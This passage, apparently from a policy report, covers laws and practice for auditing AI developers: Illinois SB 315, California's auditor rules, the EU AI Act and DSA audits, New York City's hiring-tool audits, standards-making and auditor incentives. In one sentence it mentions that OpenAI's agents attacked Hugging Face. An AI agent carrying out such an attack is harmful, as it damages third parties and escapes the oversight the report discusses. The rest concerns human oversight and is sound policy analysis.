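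Changes in evaluators' contracts would also help to decide between the two views. If demand for assurance is strong enough, developers will probably give up the power to veto reports and choose the questions over time, even where no law is likely, because an audit that outsiders do not believe is wasted money. Reluctant developers will probably start to invite evaluators too, because customers would otherwise prefer their competitors. If only the already cooperative companies open up, and they keep control over what evaluators can publish, demand is probably too weak to make audits independent.

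## Laws that require AI audits or license AI auditors

METR and other evaluators have examined frontier developers only with the developers' consent. Legislators can change this by requiring developers to hire an outside auditor. They can also set conditions on who can work as one. In 2026 Illinois required audits of large frontier developers. California wrote rules for AI auditors but did not require any frontier developer to hire one.

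### From disclosure to audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which imposes similar duties. The law firm Cooley notes that neither law requires an independent audit. Campaigners had wanted an audit requirement, but according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, both states dropped it from their final laws.

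Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the thinking behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. But officials can learn only what a company promised from its published framework, and they receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong. SB 53 does not require anyone to visit the company in between to check whether it is keeping its promises.

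The Illinois law, SB 315, repeats most of the disclosure duties and adds an annual audit of whether the developer has met them. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May 2026, and the House by 110 to 0 six days later. Both votes came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack cannot explain them.

SB 315's audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction,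 by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

### What an Illinois auditor must decide

Each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety frameworks, describes any important failures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

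The Illinois General Assembly left developers to set their own danger thresholds, so the audit mostly tests whether a company kept its own rules. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to withhold any model that can guide a beginner through eight of the ten steps needed to make a certain biological weapon. If it releases a model that can guide a beginner through nine, the auditor must report it. Releasing a model that can manage only seven complies with the framework, and the auditor has no duty to say whether eight was a sensible limit.

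The same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could broaden the audit. A developer might break this rule by wrongly announcing that its model cannot give expert help with a biological weapon, so an auditor checking the whole section would have reason to examine the evidence for that claim. However, the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor might therefore conclude only that the developer had reasonable grounds for the claim, without testing the model.

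The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. This access would be enough for an audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, but the law does not specify a level. The developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

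Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. This improves on the voluntary reviews, because one of Anthropic's agreements with METR allowed the company to stop publication altogether. But developers may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can ask to see the report, but the law lets the developer keep the redactions in that copy too, so the most important passage could be missing from the copy given to the officials who enforce the law.

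The law also sets a date for hiring the auditor but no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. Even $3 million is only 0.6 per cent of the lowest revenue that brings a developer under the law. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more, so a developer that cared only about money might choose the first fine over a thorough audit. The threat of a public lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent. Employees who work on serious safety risks also have legal protection if they report violations, so the state can learn from them what an auditor missed.

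### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes Newsom referring to concerns "raised in recent incidents", though legislators had been working on both bills since 2025.

SB 813 lets AI auditors apply for designation as an "independent verification organisation", an optional mark of quality. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide what an auditor has to show to qualify. It will consider the auditor's technical staff, its methods for assessing risk and its independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also decide when to suspend or withdraw the designation. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency. Designation is close to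 accreditation as ISO/IEC define it, since the agency judges the auditor rather than the AI system.

The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers do not have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The law also offers them little reward for doing so. An early version, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private bodies certify AI models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. In the final version, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive.

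The early version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to buy certification, and perhaps to look for the most lenient certifier. A weak assessment could then have protected a careless company, as LifeLock's case suggested. Legislators removed that danger from the bill, but in doing so they also removed most of the demand for certification that the law might have created.

AB 1405 sets compulsory rules for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Earlier drafts covered only audits that a statute required. The final wording is broader, so an evaluator whom a developer voluntarily hires to check its compliance with SB 53 would probably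 have to register.

Registered auditors must follow several rules:

- They may not audit their own work, such as a control system they designed for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who was responsible for the audited subject at the client during the previous 12 months.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.
- Their reports must state what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access.

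An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Without that rule, an auditor could go to work for a company soon after giving it a favourable report. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's independence rules are exempt from the law's own, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This should make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market.

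To register, auditors list the standards they use and explain why their methods are reliable. They do not have to pass an examination, so registration does not prove that an auditor is good, and the state must announce that registering them is not an endorsement. Under the law, the audit report goes to the client, and no one has to publish it.

The Illinois audits begin a year before California must have its registry in place, so the first compulsory audits of frontier developers may take place before any state has a working list of AI auditors. The two states planned their laws separately, and California's registration rule seems to cover only audits under California law, so an auditor could work in Illinois without registering. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that California's laws are a first step towards future audit requirements. If so,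 California, unlike Illinois, is preparing auditors before it requires audits.

Virginia considered going further than California. According to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), a bill introduced in January 2026 would have let a state agency license organisations that verify AI systems. Legislators reduced it to a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) asked the commission to consider whether AI risks can be measured well enough for such a scheme, what other states do and what licensing would cost. The commission received $25,000 for the work and had to report by 1 November. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such audits, says it expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

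### Self-assessment in the European Union and a voluntary market in Britain

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk AI system, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets credit. For most of these uses, the company does the assessment itself. It checks its quality system, technical records and design process against the law, then signs a declaration. This is first-party assurance backed by legal liability, as with the CE mark on most toys.

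Outside assessment is compulsory in some cases. If AI is a safety component of a product that a notified body must already assess, such as many medical devices, the same body assesses the AI. Companies that make systems for identifying people from their faces or other physical features can assess their own systems only if they fully apply European standards. Otherwise, including when no such standards exist, they must go to a notified body. American business groups, by contrast, have treated a lack of standards as a reason for less outside checking.

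None of these assessments is compulsory yet. In 2026, partly because the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those that run chatbots. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, roughly a hundred times the largest single penalty in Illinois.

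The Commission's evaluators do not depend on the developer for their fee or their next contract. But the Commission can choose whether to evaluate a model, while an Illinois developer must be audited every year whether or not officials suspect anything. The two laws could work well together, since a regulator could use routine audits to decide where to look more closely.

Cooley describes stricter rules in Vietnam, where high-risk AI systems need conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before release and again after significant changes.

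Britain plans to build a market for AI assurance without requiring anyone to buy it. In its 2025 roadmap, the government proposed an £11 million fund for new methods and a group of professional bodies and other organisations to write a code of ethics and describe the skills that AI assurance requires. The government preferred to begin by certifying or registering individual professionals, and thought it too early to accredit whole companies. California's approach is similar, except that it will eventually forbid unregistered auditors from doing certain work. Britain's plan therefore depends more on companies choosing to buy assurance.

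### A federal audit law and the threat to state laws

A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the draft behind it adopted and expanded the audit requirement from the Illinois bill. The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check.

The first is an annual audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. It would apply to companies that over three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. These thresholds would cover companies that train powerful models but have not yet sold much, which the Illinois revenue threshold would exclude.

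The second applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A federally licensed organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the developer follows them. They are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the expected benefits are worth 100 and a catastrophe would cause harm of 5,000. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, because the expected harm is 50, but fails at 3 per cent, where the expected harm is 150. An assessor would have to distinguish between these two probabilities, which no existing test of an AI model can do reliably.

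The bill would give assessors a strong reason to be careful. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Its position would be similar to that of a boiler insurer, which paid when its inspectors were wrong. The exception might also encourage assessors to protect themselves by recommending every remedy they could think of.

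LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

A federal law could also weaken state audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from two of the same sponsors that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports that the sponsors want the FRONTIER Act to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge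 such laws in court.

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws failed. AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act* reports that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and that an attempt to attach a ban to a defence bill also failed. Illinois prepared for a federal law by letting developers follow federal rules instead of its own, but only if the federal rules require an independent audit at least as strict as the state's. That condition would not help if Congress overrode the state law.

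| Law | Must an outsider check the developer? | What it requires of the checker |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Competence and no financial interest in the developer |
| California SB 813 | No | Optional designation, with criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registration from January 2029 for audits under state law |
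| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only for some, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Approval by a national government |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, every year for compliance audits | Competence, and a federal licence to assess the largest developers |

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required some AI audits for longer than any of these governments. It passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool.

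The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer has to publish that number, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 could meet every requirement, although the employer might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5 per cent) and 13 notices. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it. Some employers may not have used such software, and the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other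 factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that test.

The auditors also had difficulty because the law did not clearly define which tools it covered or who counted as independent. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) reports this finding from interviews with 16 people who had experience of the audits. Companies and their auditors had to settle these questions themselves, often in ways that left job applicants without protection.

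The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring software did not reach the right place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

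A complaint system was a poor choice for this law because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them. Privacy seals had the same weakness.

The Illinois law should avoid some of these problems. It covers a handful of large companies instead of thousands of employers. From January 2027, each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then compare that list with the published audits. Developers also pay fees to cover the scheme's running costs, so enforcement should depend less on the state's general budget.

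But a developer must first accept that the law applies to it. Revenue is fairly easy to check, but the amount of computing that went into a model is often secret. A company could claim that its models fall just below 10²⁶ operations, and it would then have no duty to admit an auditor who might find otherwise. The attorney general would need to investigate, perhaps after a tip from an employee.

Illinois also needs enough qualified auditors. METR spent 11 weeks on one question about Anthropic's research. If ten developers each needed an audit of that length, one team would take more than two years to finish a single year's audits. Accounting firms could supply more staff, but the law requires auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, who are scarce. If too few of these experts are available by 2028, developers could still meet the deadline by hiring auditors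 who know much more about compliance than about AI models.

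## Whether standards must come before audits

The main objection to the Illinois audit mandate was that nobody had agreed on what an AI audit should measure. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026), testifying for the internet trade association NetChoice, warned that developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that state senator John Curran saw nothing in an early draft to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could conduct the audits.

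The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, asked the governor to veto the bill. Its *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) argued that Illinois should first find out whether qualified auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how to keep their results consistent and whether the state should license them. The governor signed the bill a month later.

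### The case for waiting and the reply

The argument for waiting has four steps:

1. An audit compares something with criteria, so it cannot begin without them.
2. Nobody has agreed on criteria for the safety of AI systems.
3. Auditors will therefore invent their own criteria or accept the client's, and the public will wrongly treat the results as comparable.
4. Legislators should not require audits until standards exist.

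An audit by definition needs criteria, and AI largely lacks agreed ones. BSA points out that NTIA, which recommended outside checks for high-risk AI, also called the "current dearth of consensus technical standards" a barrier. But criteria do not have to come from a formal standard. The Illinois audit, for example, mostly relies on the developer's own published promises.

Manheim and colleagues distinguish AI standards, which set requirements for a system or its maker, from AI audit standards, which set requirements for how an auditor works. A limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon would be an AI standard, while a rule that auditors must repeat a sample of the developer's tests would be an audit standard. An auditor could have excellent rules for gathering evidence and still not know what level of danger is acceptable.

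Supporters of early audits reply that criteria grow out of repeated audits. Auditors learn which questions expose faults, other auditors copy the useful ones, and a standards body eventually writes them down. American accountants, for example, made inventory checks standard only after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, predicts that the Illinois law will have a similar effect on AI auditing, since auditors have until 2028 to prepare.

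There is some small-scale evidence that AI audits can come before formal standards. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) wrote interview questions, a rubric of good practice and a report template for outside assessors. They tried these on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found problems specific to each system without a formal standard to guide them. But they were testing their own method, on only two systems, and neither was a frontier model.

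### How a formal standard is made

Most international AI standards come from ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations, one per country. If enough members support a proposal, the experts they nominate write a draft in a committee. The committee revises the draft until it reaches consensus, meaning that no important group still strongly opposes a major point, even if not everyone agrees.

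The national members then vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries participating in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote and 20 approve, the draft reaches two-thirds but fails because the 10 votes against exceed a quarter. The process often takes about three years.

Taking part in a standards committee is expensive, and experts usually depend on their employers for time and travel. A large developer can assign an engineer for three years much more easily than a charity or a small company can. BSA supports standards processes led by the private sector because they draw on industry's technical knowledge. Manheim and colleagues object that standards written by industry lack credibility. Both have a point, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies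 whose models need testing.

AI standards also have a problem that boiler standards did not, because developers may train their models on any test questions a standard publishes. A standard could instead specify how to design a test and keep the questions secret. But then two auditors could follow the same standard and ask questions of different difficulty.

### What the existing AI standards cover

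| Document | What it covers | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI work | A certifier found that the management system met the requirements |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier is fit to do that work |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | How an organisation finds, measures and handles AI risks | Nothing formal, because NIST issues no certificate |
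| AIUC-1 (2025) | AI agents and the company's controls over them | An auditor found that the agents and controls met a private standard |

None of ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 42006 and the NIST framework specifies how much help with a biological weapon a model may give. ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard only for audits of management systems. The NIST framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Kim and colleagues regard the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly as tools for organisations to govern themselves.

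AIUC-1 comes closest to testing a product, because it requires technical tests of the agent as well as checks on company policies. It is not a formal standard, since the insurance company AIUC can revise it without a vote of national members. This lets AIUC respond quickly when someone finds a new way to attack agents. But a buyer has to trust AIUC to keep the requirements strict, even though AIUC also wants more companies to use the standard.

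### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tells a buyer

If an AI supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a bank considering that supplier can conclude that it has an AI policy, has named the people responsible for it, and has procedures for assessing risks and correcting mistakes. An outsider has checked that these exist and that staff use them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check every year, so the supplier has to keep the procedures running.

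The supplier decides how much risk is acceptable, and the certifier checks that it made and recorded that decision in an orderly way. The certificate therefore does not show that the supplier's model passed any particular safety test. Two suppliers could earn the same certificate even if one refuses to release a model that can guide a beginner through three steps of making a weapon and the other allows the release of a model that can guide a beginner through seven.

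The bank should also read the scope of the certificate, which may cover only some of the supplier's products or offices. If the scope excludes the product the bank wants, the certificate is of little use to the bank. A separate statement of applicability lists the controls the supplier uses and explains why it left others out.

Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In May 2026 METR found that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Both judgements could be correct, because the certifier examined how the company was run and METR examined an argument about its models. A buyer worried about careless management would learn more from the certificate than from METR's finding, which is more relevant to the risk of catastrophe.

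### Europe's late standards

The EU tried to have detailed standards ready before its main AI rules took effect. In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. The request covered ten subjects, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025.

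As with toys, once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply. European drafters could not adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as it stood, because it mainly helps an organisation manage its own risks and goals, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A committee of engineers can agree more easily on how to measure a system's error rate than on how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable.

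CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. In October 2025 they let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and allowed a draft to skip its final vote if it had already passed an earlier one. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. These measures saved time but gave national members less chance to object to late changes.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI until standards and other guidance were available, with a final date by which the duties would apply regardless. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have begun.

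This supports the business groups' warning that companies struggle to prepare for a law without standards. But the standards were not strictly necessary, since a company could show compliance in another way, and the AI Act lets the Commission write its own specifications if standards are late. The request for the standards came from the planned law, so legislation started the work on them. The European experience also shows a drawback of waiting for standards, because each delay in them gives companies a reason to ask for a delay in the law.

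### Audits of large platforms without settled criteria

The EU required audits of large online platforms before there were standards to audit them against. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Auditors must judge compliance with duties such as acting on illegal content, protecting children and reducing "systemic risks" to society. Many of these duties are broad, and no standard defined how to meet them.

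CCIA Europe (2023) warned before the first audits that letting each auditor choose its methods "could lead to disparate audit reports". The final rules partly resolved this in the platforms' favour. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* says that auditors would base their criteria on the benchmarks each platform's managers already used, as many auditors and platforms had requested. An auditor could comment on a poor benchmark but, in Deloitte's reading, could not replace it.

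The first DSA audit reports appeared in late 2024. They covered 19 services and 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Checkbox* that the auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts. The standard covers how auditors gather evidence, but not what a platform must do to protect a child. Under it, auditors can inspect records, watch a procedure, question staff, ask third parties for confirmation or repeat a procedure themselves.

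Solarova and colleagues compared the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be children. EY said it had confirmed that YouTube distinguished adults from children with reasonable accuracy, but it published no error rate. EY accepted the ages that Facebook users gave. A 12-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult under Facebook's definition, while YouTube's system might recognise the child from other information.

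The platforms must also let users change how the service recommends posts. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings worked. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion because it could not get enough evidence that the settings had worked throughout the year. Solarova and colleagues noticed that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave platforms less favorable conclusions than auditors who made unsupported claims. If this became normal, a platform might prefer an auditor who asked fewer questions.

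The platforms differ, so different conclusions about them could all be right. Solarova and colleagues also read only the public versions of four reports. The differences in method are stronger evidence of a problem than the different conclusions, because the legal duties were the same. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* also reports that auditors interpreted the rules on paid posts by influencers differently but found all eight platforms compliant.

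The most serious disagreement concerned duties that the Commission was already investigating. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook. EY said the Commission might have important evidence that EY had not seen. Albert reports that a trade body for large audit firms recommended withholding conclusions in this way, and suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. FTI Consulting, which audited X, reached conclusions anyway and found that X had not properly assessed some of its risks. X rejected FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired BDO for the next audit.

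Holznagel blames the auditors more than the lack of standards. EY copied the wording of the law into its report as the "audit criteria", added Facebook's own definitions where they existed, and had agreed with the company not to interpret the law. EY also gave no assurance about the design or operation of YouTube's algorithms. FTI did better with the same law. For example, it used published readability tests to judge whether X's terms were easy to understand. An auditor willing to defend its criteria can therefore set reasonable ones without waiting for a standards body.

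A Commission official was more positive, calling the first round largely a success and saying many companies were already correcting problems (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). The reports also showed how platforms interpreted the law. Holznagel learned from them that Facebook's threshold for posting illegal content "frequently" began at seven violations in a year. Regulators and campaigners can now debate that number, which makes it easier to agree on a better one.

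### Whether the second round was more consistent

The audit firm Forvis Mazars had expected auditors and platforms to share an understanding of the criteria by the second round, in 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found some progress. Most reports now included a table of conclusions for each duty, which made them easier to compare. The share of positive conclusions rose from 72 to 79 per cent, and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. This could mean that platforms had improved or that auditors had become more lenient. KPMG itself audits platforms.

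Even so, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall. A few failures can be enough to produce a negative opinion. A service with 50 duties and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one independently would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Readers can infer little from this kind of overall opinion about how serious the failures were.

Auditors still disagreed about how to treat ongoing Commission investigations. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although X had no negative conclusion on any single duty. For the same reason, EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion. Counts of the results also differ. In *From regulation to reality* (2024), van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank of KPMG counted 18 negative reports out of 19 in the first round, but KPMG's later figure of 84 per cent implies 16.

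This is fairly good evidence that audits without agreed criteria will be inconsistent, but weaker evidence that criteria grow out of audits. Two rounds of audits produced clearer reports, but some of the new criteria came from the Commission, which published guidelines on protecting children in 2025. KPMG said auditors needed more guidance on systemic risks as well.

The third round of reports was out by 1 December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduced a searchable library of the reports, which should make contradictions easier to find. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. OpenAI will therefore need a yearly audit of ChatGPT's compliance with its duties under the DSA, though this will not be a general audit of how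 safe its models are.

### What an Illinois auditor can use

The Illinois General Assembly told auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but did not define the phrase. American accountants use almost the same words for their rules on auditing financial statements. Those rules would help an auditor plan the work and keep records, but they would not help the auditor decide whether a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens was any good.

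ISAE 3000, or the similar American standards for assurance on other subjects, would fit better. In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the British accountants' institute, says that ISAE 3000 can be applied to AI but that people still disagree about whether it is sufficient. An auditor could combine it with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's early standard, and use ISO/IEC 42001 as a checklist for the developer's internal controls. The law allows this combination but does not require it, so two auditors could make different choices.

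In the earlier example, a developer promises to withhold any model able to guide a beginner through eight of the ten steps to a biological weapon. That promise is specific enough that an auditor could check whether the developer had broken it, even without an AI standard. Using the methods in ISAE 3000, the auditor could inspect the test records, interview the testers, ask outside evaluators to confirm their results and repeat some of the tests.

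Many promises are less specific. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives the example of a developer saying that it "may also solicit external expert input". The developer could keep that promise without ever asking for such input. The audit could therefore favour developers with vague frameworks unless auditors say which commitments they could not check. The Center suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

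Bos also objected that the bill banned models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk without specifying whether a 0.1 per cent chance was reasonable. That would have been a serious difficulty, but the section that auditors must check under the final law contains no such ban. A similar problem remains with crimes that a model commits without "meaningful human oversight", because the law does not specify how much oversight is meaningful.

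### Which claims need a standard first

The evidence does not support one order for every kind of audit. An auditor can already check a developer's claim to have followed its own rules, provided the rules are specific. Waiting for a formal standard would delay useful work, such as finding out whether a developer skipped a test it had promised to run.

Claims about test results need published methods more than they need a formal standard. If a developer says its model completed seven of ten steps, another team can use the published method to repeat the test and see whether it gets the same result. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning and gaps in OpenAI's evidence before anyone had agreed on a standard for such reviews. These findings count against the strict view that standards must come before audits, though they do not show that a second evaluator would have found the same problems.

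A claim that a model is "safe enough" is different, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If each developer decides for itself, two developers may both receive favourable audits even though their models pose very different levels of danger. The DSA audits had this problem with children's ages and systemic risks. For such claims, a public body should set at least provisional criteria before governments or buyers rely on the audits. A safety certificate, by definition, requires an existing standard.

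Legislators can therefore start with audits of specific promises and test results, and leave verdicts on overall safety until later. The early audits will help develop criteria for those verdicts only if auditors publish enough detail for others to compare their methods and someone is responsible for settling the differences. ASME did this for American boilers after state rules began to conflict. The Illinois law requires auditors to explain their methods but does not make anyone responsible for turning those methods into a standard.

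## Whether auditors paid by the audited company report what they find

Good criteria are of little use if the auditor has a reason not to apply them. Illinois developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and can replace them the next year.

Suppose an auditor finds that a model gives more help with a biological weapon than its developer claims. An honest report would lose the auditor a contract renewal worth 100. A false report would keep the contract, but would cost the auditor 400 in lawsuits and lost clients if anyone found out. The auditor therefore gains from lying only if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected cost of lying is 40, which is less than the renewal is worth, but at 50 per cent it is 200.

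The Illinois law forbids audit fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that this is not enough, because the auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable report. The bias can also be unintentional. An auditor who likes the client's staff may give them the benefit of the doubt on a close question without thinking about the contract.

Supporters of the demand view would answer that a well-known auditor has much more than 400 to lose. If a scandal would cost it 2,000, honest reporting is more profitable whenever the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent.

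### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had made audits compulsory for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired an auditor, who measured its air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

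Under the rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

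The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
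4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of these plants without warning the auditors.

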